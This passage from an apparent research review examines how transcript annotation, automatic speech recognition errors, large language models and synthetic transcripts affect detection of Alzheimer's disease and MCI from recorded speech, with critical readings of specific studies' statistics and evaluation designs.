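A language model has already had some training on these marks, so they avoid the format problem of CHAT codes. No transcriber has to judge the length of a pause, and the method works the same way for patients and controls, unless background noise disturbs the alignment more in one group.

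The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. *LLM-Anchored Paralinguistic Enrichment for Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (2026) compares fixed categories with repeating a single marker for longer pauses. Fixed categories depend on thresholds but keep the text short, while repeated markers can make it much longer. Most methods of either kind also ignore stretched words, such as "theee" while someone searches for a noun, although the same timestamps would reveal them.

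Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Early Detection of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias From Spontaneous Speech*, tested automatic pause marks on 1,189 DementiaBank recordings, more than twice as many as the Pitt corpus has. Software produced both the transcripts and the timings. The pause marks consistently improved the text models. The best text model, BERT with pauses, was 66.2% accurate at distinguishing healthy people, people with MCI and people with Alzheimer's disease.

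That is only seven points better than calling everyone healthy, which would be right for 59% of the group. A speech model that used the audio directly reached 73.1%, so a system with access to the sound may not need pauses written into the text. The marks are most useful when a team can keep or share only transcripts, for example because a voice would identify the speaker.

Software is less dependable for other codes. Farzana and colleagues ran a program that detects interrupted speech on the ADReSS transcripts. It found about 73% of repeated words, but only 50% of single words that speakers corrected and 43% of words in corrected phrases. Repetitions are easy to detect because the same words occur twice. To recognise a self-correction, the program has to identify the abandoned attempt in a phrase like "has her hand up finger up to her mouth". People also still have to annotate at least some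 recordings to train and test programs like this.

### Explaining a result to a clinician

A screening model that outputs only "dementia" gives a doctor little evidence to assess. With the codes in an annotated transcript, a clinician can see that someone abandoned four sentences and used the wrong word for the jar, listen to those moments and decide whether they matter. Khanna and colleagues similarly argue for using a few selected signs, because a doctor can interpret a count of long pauses more easily than a mixture of many features.

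On its own, a count of repetitions and self-corrections is weak evidence for a diagnosis. In the ADReSS training set, people with Alzheimer's disease repeated or corrected themselves about 4.4 times on average, compared with 2.4 times for controls. These averages are close and individuals vary widely, so many healthy people will exceed the patients' average. Counts are still useful for describing someone's speech or following it over several years.

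Expert codes explain a model's decision only if the model used them, for example as a handful of counts in a simple formula. If a classifier uses GPT embeddings of a plain transcript, someone can add codes afterwards and show the doctor a list of self-corrections. That list describes the person's speech, but the classifier may have based its decision on something else, such as vague nouns or the person's failure to mention the sink in the picture.

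Researchers have also tried to explain models without expert codes. Li and colleagues used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features that contributed to it, to relate their best speech model to measurable properties of voice and language. This costs less than expert annotation, but the explanation is an approximation, and a doctor can't check it by rereading the transcript.

Researchers who study language in dementia also need the codes to compute measures such as mean utterance length and error rates, which an embedding can't replace even if it predicts the diagnosis well.

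### Which annotations can researchers drop?

The answer depends on whether the transcript will only feed a classifier or will also serve to describe the person's speech.

| Annotation | For training a classifier | For measuring or explaining speech |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitions and self-corrections | Keep the words and drop the codes | Keep both |
| Fillers | Probably optional, but treat all transcripts alike | Keep |
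| Pauses | Measure them with software, or use the audio | Measure them with software |
| Unintelligible speech | Drop the code | Keep it, because it shows where words are missing |
| Word errors | Drop the code and keep the word the person said | Keep it, and hide the diagnosis from the transcriber |

The case for dropping error codes is the least tested. Khanna and colleagues left them out of every version of their transcripts, as did Zhao and colleagues. Only the comparison by Mehdoui and colleagues may include them, where they would be mixed with all the other codes. No study here shows that error codes improve a classifier, and they are the codes most likely to be influenced by a transcriber's expectations. They are therefore a poor use of a limited budget for screening, though they may still contain information.

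Nearly all of this evidence comes from English descriptions of one picture. In a long conversation, self-corrections may be more frequent and more informative, and they may be harder for a language model to recognise without annotation codes. A team working with conversations could annotate a sample and compare the plain and annotated versions before deciding which to use.

A team can reverse most of these decisions while it still has the recordings, because a transcriber can add codes later. If privacy rules require the team to delete the audio, it should first save each word's start and end times, because nobody can recover the pauses from a plain transcript.

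## Can speech recognition replace the human transcriber?

Models detect dementia from automatic transcripts of picture descriptions about as well as from human transcripts, even when the software gets a third of the words wrong. But automatic transcripts work poorly for counting repetitions and broken-off words, because most speech recognition software leaves these out.

Replacing the transcriber is a harder test of scalability than dropping the annotation codes. In most comparisons of plain and annotated transcripts, a person had typed every word. A screening tool on a phone has no transcriber, so software has to transcribe the recording, and the classifier has to work despite the errors in the transcript.

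### Counting recognition errors

Researchers usually score speech recognition by its word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

N is the number of words in a human transcript of the recording. S is the number of words the software replaced with a different word, D is the number it left out, and I is the number it added.

Suppose someone says "the um the boy is is falling off the stool" and the software writes "the boy is falling off the school". It has left out three of the ten words and replaced one, so the WER is 40%.

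The word error rate (WER) depends on the human transcript. If the transcriber had typed only "the boy is falling off the stool", the same output would contain one error in seven words, a WER of 14%. Many evaluations remove fillers before counting errors, so a recogniser can have a low WER and still drop every "um". WER also counts all words equally, although losing "stool" probably matters more for a diagnosis than losing a second "is".

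### Why recognisers leave out "um"

OpenAI's recogniser Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts of uneven quality. It often writes what a speaker meant to say, without the fillers and repetitions. *CrisperWhisper* (Wagner, Thallinger and Zusag, 2024) calls this an "intended" style, as opposed to a verbatim one. This style suits subtitles and meeting notes, but it omits much of what CHAT codes record.

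Kim (2026), in *UMAI*, measured how often Qwen3-ASR, a recent speech recogniser, leaves out fillers. In recordings of meetings, it transcribed only 201 of 3,067 instances of "uh" and "um", or 6.6%. It had usually detected some trace of them. A recogniser ranks the possible next words at each step, and where someone had said "um", the filler typically ranked second or third, behind the word the speaker said next.

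Kim's program reads the recogniser's internal calculations and inserts the missing fillers. This raised the share of spoken fillers that appear in the transcript to 74%, with few false ones, and processing took 14% longer. But the approach failed for repetitions and broken-off words. The recogniser merged repeated words into one, and when it began to write a broken-off word, it immediately turned it into a complete one, such as "probably".

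Losing repetitions is probably worse for diagnosis than losing fillers. Accuracy fell when Farzana and colleagues deleted repeated words, while Khanna and colleagues found no benefit from keeping fillers.

### Recognisers built to keep hesitations

Wagner and colleagues made a verbatim recogniser, CrisperWhisper, by retraining Whisper on meetings and podcasts whose transcripts include fillers. They also made the spaces between words separate units of text, which lets CrisperWhisper time pauses more precisely. On meetings, WER fell from 16.8% to 9.7%, mostly because CrisperWhisper left out fewer words.

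Wagner and colleagues also tested CrisperWhisper on recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, in which Whisper had invented text. They found no harmful invented text, but on ten recordings CrisperWhisper got stuck in a loop, repeating the same text. They fixed this by deleting any word shorter than 50 milliseconds. In a dementia tool, a loop that this filter missed would look like a patient repeating a phrase.

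CrisperWhisper still misses many of the speech features that matter most. In *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition*, Wormald and Harrington (2026) ran it on five-minute samples of conversation from 13 young men in Bradford and Leicester. It correctly transcribed 93% of fillers and 73–78% of repeated or interrupted phrases, but only 30–56% of repeated or broken-off words. The researchers made their reference transcripts by correcting CrisperWhisper's output, so any mistake they overlooked was scored as correct.

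There is little evidence yet that verbatim recognisers improve diagnosis. In *Linguistic and Audio Embedding-Based Machine Learning for Alzheimer's Dementia*, Devahi, Priyadarshinee and colleagues (2025) chose CrisperWhisper because it keeps "um" and "uh". They were working on the PROCESS challenge, which had the same three tasks as PROCESS-2. Their best model had a macro-F1 of 0.497 for three groups. They did not train the same model on ordinary Whisper transcripts, so it is unclear whether the choice of recogniser helped.

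### Can recognition errors help a diagnosis?

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked in *Useful Blunders* whether a speech recogniser's mistakes might contain information about dementia. They transcribed the ADReSS recordings with five speech models, all versions of wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT. They ran each model with and without extra training on Cookie Theft descriptions from Wisconsin, and with and without a language model that favours likely word sequences, which produced 20 sets of transcripts. For each set, they trained BERT on 108 speakers and tested it on the other 48.

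| Transcripts | WER | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 82.6% |
| From the least accurate recogniser | 55.9% | About 2 points below human |
| From the recogniser best for diagnosis | 36.1% | 86.7% |
| From the most accurate recogniser | 28.5% | About 2 points above human |

Classifiers trained on most of the automatic transcript sets did better than those trained on the human transcripts. The researchers suggest that recognisers make systematic errors on impaired speech, which a classifier can learn. Suppose a recogniser writes nonsense syllables for 40% of patients but only 15% of healthy speakers. A classifier trained on its output will learn to treat these errors as a sign of dementia.

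Li and colleagues calculated how much each piece of text contributed to BERT's predictions and found that the model did use such errors. Non-words, stray single letters and empty transcripts shifted its predictions towards "dementia", while mentions of the overflowing sink or the curtains shifted them towards "healthy".

The researchers listened to the audio behind the stray letters and found most of it nearly inaudible, with very quiet speech and a lot of noise. Patients may speak more softly or turn away from the microphone, but poor equipment or the noise reduction in ADReSS, which cut out some participants' speech, could produce the same fragments. A human transcript contains little trace of recording quality, but speech recognition can turn noise into nonsense words. A model trained on automatic transcripts can therefore still learn shortcuts from the audio, even though its input is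 text.

The advantage over human transcripts is also small. Accuracy was 86.7% with speech recognition and 82.6% with human transcripts, a difference of about two correct diagnoses among 48 people, and the 86.7% was the best of 20 results. Li and colleagues repeated the training 100 times for each set, but always tested on the same 48 people.

A larger comparison on the same 48 people gives less reason to think that transcription errors help. In *Beyond Manual Transcripts*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025) produced 36 sets of automatic transcripts with 18 recognisers, each used before and after extra training on picture descriptions. With BERT embeddings, the human transcripts gave an accuracy of 81.7%. Only seven of the 36 automatic sets did better, and two matched it. The best reached 84.6%, equivalent to classifying between one and two more people correctly.

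More accurate speech recognition did not consistently lead to better diagnosis. The seven sets that beat the human transcripts had word error rates from 28% to 54%, while the set with the lowest rate, 26.4%, reached only 79.2% in diagnosis. The researchers still conclude that recognition errors may provide useful cues, but a few of 36 similar sets would also beat the human transcripts by chance.

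Neither experiment was fully automatic, because both teams used timestamps from the human transcripts to isolate the participant's speech before recognition. A deployed tool would have to separate the patient's speech from the examiner's by itself.

### How a classifier survives so many errors

Automatic transcripts can work as well as human ones, even with many errors. Kang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, looked at which words the software got wrong. They trained a classifier on human transcripts from ADReSS and tested it on both human and automatic ones. The classifier was 88% accurate on both, although the speech recogniser had a word error rate of 33.9%.

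In the 40 cases where both transcripts led to the same verdict, 60% of the software's errors were in common words such as "the" and "is". The software got only 14.3% of picture-related words such as "cookie" and "sink" wrong. When the researchers deleted common words from the human transcripts, the average verdict moved towards "dementia" but did not reach it. Deleting most of the picture-related words changed it to "dementia".

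The recogniser had an advantage here because Kang and colleagues had adapted it to the Pitt corpus, where everyone describes this picture. They do not report whether they left the ADReSS test speakers out of the adaptation data.

Equal accuracy also concealed a change in the kind of mistake:

| Transcripts | Patients missed (of 24) | Healthy people wrongly flagged (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4 | 2 |
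| Automatic | 1 | 5 |

If these rates held in a clinic with 950 healthy visitors, false alarms would rise from about 79 to about 198. The difference comes from three people, so its size is very uncertain. But an increase makes sense, because a transcript with missing words resembles one from a person who said less. A team that switches from human to automatic transcripts should therefore reset the classifier's threshold.

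Tests scored by counting correct answers also depend on content words. *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (Braun, Witzl and colleagues, 2026) contains recordings of 208 people from nine German memory clinics. In a task where participants name as many animals as they can in a minute, Whisper's word error rate was 17.7%, but scores computed from its transcripts had a correlation of 0.99 with scores computed from human transcripts.

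### Does a larger recogniser give better results?

*Impact of automatic speech recognition quality on Alzheimer's disease detection* (Samanta, March 2026) benchmarks two sizes of the Whisper recogniser, "base" and the larger "small", on the 166 training recordings of ADReSSo. Samanta trained two simple classifiers, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM), on weighted counts of words and word pairs from the transcripts. Running five-fold cross-validation five times with different random divisions gave 25 scores for each combination of recogniser and classifier.

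| Classifier | UAR, Whisper base | UAR, Whisper small | Published p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.749 | 0.776 | 0.022 | About 0.37 |
| Linear SVM | 0.735 | 0.785 | 0.0007 | About 0.16 |

Samanta concludes that transcript quality matters more than the choice of classifier, since the two classifiers did not differ significantly on the Whisper small transcripts (p = 0.30). However, the published tests treat the 25 scores as independent, even though they all come from the same 166 people and any two training sets share most of their speakers. The last column applies a standard correction for this overlap, which divides the t-statistics by about 2.7. With this correction, neither improvement is statistically significant.

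The benchmark includes no human transcripts or word error rates, so it can't show how close either version comes to a human transcriber. Its list of informative words also points to a problem. The terms most associated with Alzheimer's include "tell", "okay" and "picture", and the pairs "tell going" and "going picture", which Samanta interprets as signs of vague speech.

But ADReSSo recordings include the examiner, and Samanta describes no step that removes the examiner's speech. The analysis also dropped common words before counting pairs, so an instruction such as "Please tell me everything you see going on in this picture" would shrink to "tell going picture". The classifier was probably using the examiner's words, and examiners may have repeated instructions more often for patients. Some of Whisper small's advantage could even come from transcribing the examiner better.

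### Automatic transcripts of long interviews

Picture descriptions are short and predictable, so a clinical interview is a tougher test. *Reading between the Lines* (Braun, Rüggeberg and colleagues, 2026) used interviews of 6 to 34 minutes with 154 patients at a German memory clinic. Psychologists asked about memory, daily life, mood and sleep. The people without impairment came from the same clinic, which avoids many of the differences between patients and volunteers that could make the groups easy to tell apart.

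The researchers compared professional transcripts, which mark pauses, fillers and changes of speaker, with Whisper transcripts to which they had added the length of each pause in seconds. Language models then estimated the severity of each person's dementia and depression on a scale from 0 to 4. They either rated severity directly or rated features of the interview, and a separate model trained on the experts' ratings then calculated severity from those features. The table shows how far the estimates were, on average, from the experts' ratings. The direct ratings come from Mistral 3.1, and the other rows show the best combination of model and features.

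| Task | Professional transcripts | Whisper with pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Dementia, direct rating | 1.29 | 1.17 |
| Dementia, trained model | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Depression, direct rating | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Depression, trained model | 0.58 | 0.60 |

For practical purposes, the two kinds of transcript did equally well. The gaps of 0.02 are much smaller than the variation between test folds, which was often around 0.1. For direct ratings of dementia, the automatic transcripts gave a smaller error in all five model set-ups. Braun and colleagues suggest that the pause lengths helped, but this is unclear because they did not test Whisper transcripts without pauses, and the professional transcripts also marked pauses.

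The result is encouraging for automatic screening, but it provides little evidence about how well Whisper captures speech symptoms. Patients in these interviews describe their memory problems and low moods, and a transcript can convey those descriptions even if it omits filler words such as "um".

### Whose speech does the software get wrong?

If a classifier learns from recognition errors, it matters who causes them. Several recent studies report WER by degree of impairment:

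| Speech | Recogniser | No impairment | MCI | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARLO, picture description | Whisper large | 7.6% | 10.5% | 18.5% |
| PARLO, retelling a story | Whisper large | 10.8% | 17.7% | 25.2% |
| Reading voice commands | Whisper small and medium | 12% | 14% | 32% |
| Nuremberg, recalling objects after a delay | Whisper large | 34% | 40% | 49% |
| Nuremberg, naming a series of letters | Whisper large | 105% | 53% | 63% |

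All clinics in the PARLO corpus used the same model of iPad, so differences in equipment are unlikely to explain the gap. In *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026) analysed 83 older Americans reading voice commands such as "Alexa, what time is it?" Everyone read the same words, so vocabulary can't explain the gap either. Error rates were higher for quieter speech and for speech with less steady loudness, both of which were more common in the dementia group.

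So impaired speech often does cause more recognition errors, as the idea behind *Useful Blunders* requires. But the signal is weakest for people with MCI, whom screening most needs to find. Cohn and colleagues found no significant difference in errors between this group and healthy speakers, although the MCI group was defined by a test score, and differences may be larger in spontaneous speech.

The gap in word error rate (WER) between people with and without dementia also shrinks as recognisers improve. After adjustment for age, race and other traits, the regression by Cohn and colleagues implies that the dementia group's WER was about 22 points higher than the healthy group's with Whisper small, but only about 6 points higher with the larger Whisper medium. A classifier that relied on these errors could therefore become less accurate when the recogniser improves.

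In one of the Nuremberg tasks, the pattern was reversed. Braun, Witzl and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls and Limits in Automatic Dementia Assessment*, used Whisper to score a standard cognitive test taken by 158 patients. In the letter task, the unimpaired group had a WER of 105%, which is possible because added words count as errors. These patients named the letters quickly and fluently, and Whisper inserted repetitions they had not spoken. More impaired patients paused between letters, which made their speech easier to transcribe. A classifier that treated repetitions in the transcript as a symptom would have flagged the least impaired patients.

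In the unimpaired group, the automatic scores for this task correlated only weakly with the experts' scores (0.18). The correlation rose to 0.91 when Braun and colleagues switched to a recogniser with a built-in grammar for the task. The errors came from a mismatch between the software and the task, not from illness.

Accent and individual speaking style can raise the word error rate (WER) as much as dementia does. Wormald and Harrington recorded 13 young men with good microphones in a quiet room, and WER ranged from 3% to 32%. The man with the highest rate articulated loosely and often broke off or repeated words. Another, from Bradford, had a WER above 14%, largely because of his regional accent, in which "the" can almost disappear from a phrase like "in the park". Yet speech recognition transcribed most of the men with Punjabi family backgrounds well, so a broad label such as ethnicity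 doesn't predict whose speech it will transcribe poorly.

The evidence on age and race among older speakers is limited. Cohn and colleagues found that neither predicted WER once they had accounted for cognitive status, but only seven of their 83 participants were Black. In Nuremberg, some patients had strong dialects and everyone wore a surgical mask, but the researchers did not measure the effects of dialect and masks separately.

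A healthy person with an unfamiliar accent could therefore get a transcript full of the fragments that BERT associated with dementia in *Useful Blunders*. Developers can check for this by comparing false-alarm rates between accents and transcribing the same test recordings with a second recogniser. If the classifier is much less accurate on the second set of transcripts, it probably depends on the first recogniser's mistakes. Developers should also keep using the version of the recogniser they tested, because an update changes the classifier's input.

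## Can large pretrained models or synthetic transcripts make up for scarce labelled data?

So far, large pretrained models and synthetic transcripts have made up for scarce labelled data only slightly. A language model has already processed a lot of text, so it might need data from fewer patients than a classifier trained from scratch. Researchers have asked such models for a diagnosis directly, shown them a few labelled transcripts first, and fine-tuned them on many more. They have also used the models to rate symptoms or write extra training transcripts. The methods that need the fewest labels do no better than BERT, a small model from 2018, when it is trained on data from 116 people. Those that match or beat BERT need about as many labels as it does.

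Much of this evidence comes from two overlapping papers by one research group at Columbia University. *Large Language Model Adaptation Strategies in Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (Taherinezhad, Momeni Nezhad and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of adapting a model, and *LLMCARE* (Zolnour, Azadmaleki and colleagues, 2025) added synthetic transcripts. Both studies transcribed ADReSSo with Amazon's speech recogniser and used 116 people for training, 50 for choosing settings and 71 for testing. The F1 scores below are for the impaired group. Of the 71 test speakers, 35 are impaired, so a model that called everyone impaired would have an F1 of 0.66.

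### Asking directly or showing a few examples

The simplest method is to prompt a model without any labelled cases. Zolnour and colleagues told the model that it was an expert in cognitive health and language, and that the text was someone's spoken description of the Cookie Theft picture. They then asked it to label the text "Healthy" or "AD", and listed no symptoms.

Researchers can give a model examples by putting a few training transcripts and their diagnoses in the prompt before the new transcript. This doesn't change the model's internal settings. Taherinezhad and colleagues tried between two and twelve examples, half from each diagnostic group. They chose the examples either at random or by using embeddings to find the transcripts most similar to the new one, least similar to it, or closest to the average of their own group.

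The table gives F1 scores on the 71 test speakers. The number in a model's name is how many billions of parameters it has. The direct-question scores come from Zolnour and colleagues, except for LLaMA 3B's. That score and all the others come from Taherinezhad and colleagues.

| Model | Direct question | A few examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3B | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| LLaMA 8B | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
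| Ministral 8B | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| MedAlpaca 7B | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| LLaMA 70B | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| LLaMA 405B | – | 0.80 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | – | 0.81 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 0.79 | – |

With examples, the larger models scored between 0.79 and 0.81, while none of the smaller ones got above 0.73. For five of the nine models, the best examples were those closest to their group's average. But the researchers needed diagnoses for all 116 training speakers to find these typical transcripts, and used another 50 to decide how many examples to show. Random examples are closest to what a clinic with only a dozen diagnosed patients would have, and they barely improved on asking without examples. The scores in the table are also the best of four selection methods on the test set, so they are probably a little too high.

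Taherinezhad and colleagues also added explanations of why each example transcript suggested impairment or health. On the 50 validation speakers, explanations written by LLaMA 405B raised LLaMA 3B's score from 0.64 to 0.78. On the test speakers, LLaMA 3B scored at most 0.66 with explanations, which was lower than its score without them. LLaMA 8B improved on the test speakers from 0.72 to 0.78 according to the results section, or 0.76 according to the abstract. The prompt that scores highest on 50 speakers may therefore not be the best one for other speakers.

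Direct answers also vary from one experiment to another. The score that Zolnour and colleagues report for the audio-language model Qwen2.5-Omni is possible only if the model classified 69 of the 71 people as impaired. Taherinezhad and colleagues tested the same model on the same people and found that it leaned towards "healthy".

The models in the table date from early 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have been released since. A current model might do considerably better when asked directly, but these two papers can't show whether it does.

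### Fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, the researchers train the model itself on labelled transcripts, usually by having it predict the word "AD" or "Healthy" after each one. Adjusting billions of settings on 116 people would invite overfitting, so Taherinezhad and colleagues used low-rank adaptation. This method freezes each original weight matrix W and learns only a small correction:

new weights = W + B × A

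Matrix B is tall and narrow and matrix A is short and wide, so together they contain few numbers. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a correction of rank 32 has about 262,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Across a whole model, there are still millions of adjustable numbers to fit using data from only 116 people.

Fine-tuning gave the best F1 score, 0.83 for LLaMA 3B, which had an AUC of 0.91. Zolnour and colleagues also tested BERT on the same speakers, training only its last layer and a small classifier, and it had an F1 of 0.83 and an AUC of 0.90. LLaMA 3B therefore scored almost no higher than BERT despite having roughly thirty times as many parameters, and LLaMA 70B did no better than LLaMA 3B.

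MedAlpaca's F1 of 0.06 is mostly due to a problem with its output. Taherinezhad and colleagues think it had trouble producing the right label word. When they replaced word prediction with a small classifier attached to the model's last layer, its F1 rose to 0.81.

The published confidence intervals of about ±0.01 cover only the variation between five training runs, not the uncertainty from using a small test set. LLaMA 8B classified 58 of the 71 test cases correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval for accuracy of 71% to 89%. The differences between the better models are too small to rank them.

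The models' errors also overlap. LLaMA 8B made 13 mistakes and GPT-4o made 15, including seven people whom both misclassified. Some of these people may be unusually hard cases or have wrong labels. In one case, the speech recogniser returned no transcript for a healthy person's clear recording, and GPT-4o classified the person as impaired.

### Using GPT-4 to rate symptoms

A language model can also measure symptoms and leave the diagnosis to a simpler classifier. Heitz and colleagues asked GPT-4 for five signs of Alzheimer's disease in speech, and it listed word-finding difficulty, poor vocabulary, simplified grammar, wrong but related words, and disorganised storytelling. GPT-4 then rated each sign from 1 to 7 in the transcripts of all 156 people in ADReSS, without seeing their diagnoses, and quoted the words behind each rating. For word-finding difficulty, it gave a 1 to someone who said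 "The mother's washing dishes" and a 7 to someone who had to ask what a plate was called.

The researchers gave these ratings and 40 standard language measures, such as average word length, to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. The table shows the AUC in ten-fold cross-validation.

| Input to the classifier | Human transcripts | Google transcripts | Whisper transcripts |
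|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 ratings only | 0.767 | 0.760 | 0.702 |
| Standard measures only | 0.885 | 0.893 | 0.874 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.900 | 0.886 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o, no random forest | 0.886 | 0.862 | 0.831 |

GPT-4's ratings raised the AUC by 0.046 on human transcripts, a statistically significant gain. On automatic transcripts, which a cheap screening tool would have to use, the gain shrank to about 0.01 and was no longer significant. Speech recognisers may remove some of the hesitant phrasing that GPT-4 was rating.

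This approach reduces the problem of having more features than speakers, because it replaces the hundreds of numbers in an embedding with five ratings. A clinician can also check each rating against the transcript. On word-finding difficulty, GPT-4 agreed with two specialists about as well as they agreed with each other (intraclass correlations of 0.53 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement). Both values indicate only moderate agreement, and the specialists could also hear the recordings.

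GPT-4 produces the ratings without needing diagnoses, but the random forest needs them for training, and each round used about 140 labelled speakers. Heitz and colleagues report no test on another dataset, so it is unclear whether the combined classifier would keep its advantage with different patients.

### Writing synthetic transcripts

When patients are scarce, a language model can write more descriptions in their style. Of the 25 studies reviewed in *Application of large language models in early screening of Alzheimer's disease*, four used language models to create or expand training data in this way, and 16 used them to identify impairment.

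Zolnour and colleagues first fine-tuned five language models on the 116 real training transcripts. Each model learned to predict the next word from the preceding words and the speaker's label. The probability of a whole transcript is the product of these steps:

P(transcript | label) = P(word 1 | label) × P(word 2 | word 1, label) × …

To write a new transcript, the model picks one word at a time from these probabilities. The researchers added the synthetic transcripts to the real ones, trained a classifier on both, and tested it only on real transcripts. The classifier combined BERT with 110 language measures. Using those measures alone, it had an F1 of 0.81 on the validation speakers but 0.67 on the test speakers, barely above the score from labelling everyone impaired.

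MedAlpaca 7B, a model fine-tuned on medical text, generated the most useful synthetic transcripts. Adding one for every real transcript raised the classifier's F1 from 0.833 to 0.854, and adding two raised it to 0.857. With three or four, F1 fell below the original score. GPT-4o's transcripts helped slightly at one per real transcript but hurt at two. The team chose the best amount using the test scores, which biases the comparison in favour of the winning version.

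With synthetic transcripts, the AUC rose only from 0.895 to 0.896, and BERT alone reached 0.900, so the transcripts did not make the classifier better at ranking patients above healthy people. The F1 gain probably reflects a changed classification for one or two people near the threshold.

Synthetic transcripts can help by varying the wording, which may keep a classifier from memorising particular phrases. But they contain no new patients. If a symptom affects one patient in 50, there is a 30% chance that none of the 60 patients in the training set has it. The language model can then generate transcripts showing that symptom only if its earlier training linked the symptom to dementia.

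Synthetic transcripts can also repeat a mistaken association. While training the language models, Zolnour and colleagues told them that impaired speech contains repetitions and filler words. Yet in the PROCESS-2 transcripts that mark fillers, healthy people used more fillers than people with dementia did. A language model can copy wrong diagnoses and traces of the transcription style too, and a larger synthetic set would give the classifier more examples of the same errors.

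Results in other fields are mixed. Zolnour and colleagues cite an autism study in which synthetic data increased recall by 13% but reduced precision by 16%.

### The Delaware test

Both Columbia papers report an "external evaluation" on the Delaware corpus, using 205 people, 99 of whom had MCI. The researchers retrained the models on 124 Delaware speakers before testing them on 41 others, so the evaluation tests whether the method works on a second dataset, but not whether a model trained only on Pittsburgh speakers works on Delaware speakers.

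The table follows the method Zolnour and colleagues used on this corpus. They chose DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, because it had performed best on that corpus. The first row assumes that 20 of the 41 test speakers had MCI, about the same proportion as in the whole group.

| Method | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Call everyone impaired | 0.656 | 0.500 |
| DistilBERT | 0.660 | – |
| DistilBERT and language measures | 0.681 | 0.629 |
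| Same, one synthetic transcript per real one | 0.728 | 0.696 |
| Same, two synthetic transcripts per real one | 0.704 | – |

Without synthetic transcripts, the method hardly improved on calling everyone impaired. The best version may be somewhat better, but its AUC varied by ±0.10 between training runs, and having only 41 test speakers adds further uncertainty. Phi-4, an audio-language model that the team also fine-tuned, scored 0.6557 in every run, which is exactly the score for calling everyone impaired.

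Taherinezhad and colleagues report much better results on the same corpus. Their GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.80 with two examples and 0.82 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.67 for Zolnour and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-4o. They used all five speaking tasks and took a majority vote for each person, while Zolnour and colleagues left out two picture descriptions that had carried little signal. Adding those two seems unlikely to explain a gap of 0.15. The vote may have helped, and the 41 test speakers may not have been the same people. The test set is also so small that 33 correct answers out of 41 would be compatible with a true accuracy between 66% and 90%.

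### What audio-language models answer directly

Audio-language models could remove the need for transcription as well as training. Zhao and colleagues asked eight open models whether each speaker describing the Cookie Theft picture was cognitively healthy or impaired, and told them that both answers were equally likely. They asked twice, swapping the order of the options, and averaged the results because some models favour a particular answer letter. The table gives unweighted average recall (UAR).

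| Model | Pitt, transcript | Pitt, audio and transcript | PROCESS-2, transcript | PROCESS-2, audio and transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Kimi-Audio | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Voxtral-Small-24B | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
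| MOSS-Audio-8B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Audio-Flamingo-Next | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

On transcripts alone, the model that did best on Pitt performed at chance on PROCESS-2, and the model that did best on PROCESS-2 performed close to chance on Pitt. Much of this comes from differences in how readily each model classifies speakers as impaired. Voxtral classified 93% of the Pitt speakers as impaired and MOSS-Audio classified all of them as impaired, while Qwen3-Omni classified only two of the 99 PROCESS-2 speakers as impaired. Noise reduction also changed how often Kimi-Audio answered "dementia", so routine audio processing can change the answer for the same speaker.

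These are fairly small models, with about 7 to 30 billion settings. Their scores are weak evidence about the largest commercial systems.

### Information inside a model is not yet a diagnosis

Zhao and colleagues then looked at activations, the numbers that a model's internal units, or neurons, produce while it processes a recording. They averaged each neuron's activation over the prompt and trained a linear classifier on these averages. Its AUC within Pitt was between 0.92 and 0.97, depending on the model and input, while the models' own answers had AUCs between 0.67 and 0.84.

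The linear classifier learned how much weight to give each neuron from 297 labelled recordings, whereas the models' own answers used none, so its result doesn't show that the models only need a better prompt to make the diagnosis. Word counts alone gave an AUC of 0.91 on the same data (standard error about 0.03 with 107 test speakers), so ordinary vocabulary may account for most of the result. Randomly chosen neurons also did nearly as well as the ones Zhao and colleagues had selected.

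The neurons that influence a model's answer may do little to separate patients from healthy people. When researchers switched off a selected 0.5% of Kimi-Audio's neurons, 88% of the healthy recordings it had classified correctly became "impaired", compared with 16% when they switched off the same number of random neurons. But Kimi-Audio's ranking of the speakers stayed mostly the same and its AUC fell by only 0.06, so the selected neurons mainly moved the threshold for classifying a recording as impaired.

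A badly placed threshold can hide how well a model separates patients from healthy people. If a model gave every patient a score above 0.8 and every healthy person a score between 0.6 and 0.7, a threshold of 0.5 would label everyone impaired, giving a UAR of 0.5 despite an AUC of 1. Moving the threshold would fix this, but choosing a new one requires labelled cases from the clinic where the model will be used. A new threshold also wouldn't close the whole gap in Pitt, because the direct answers had lower AUCs too.

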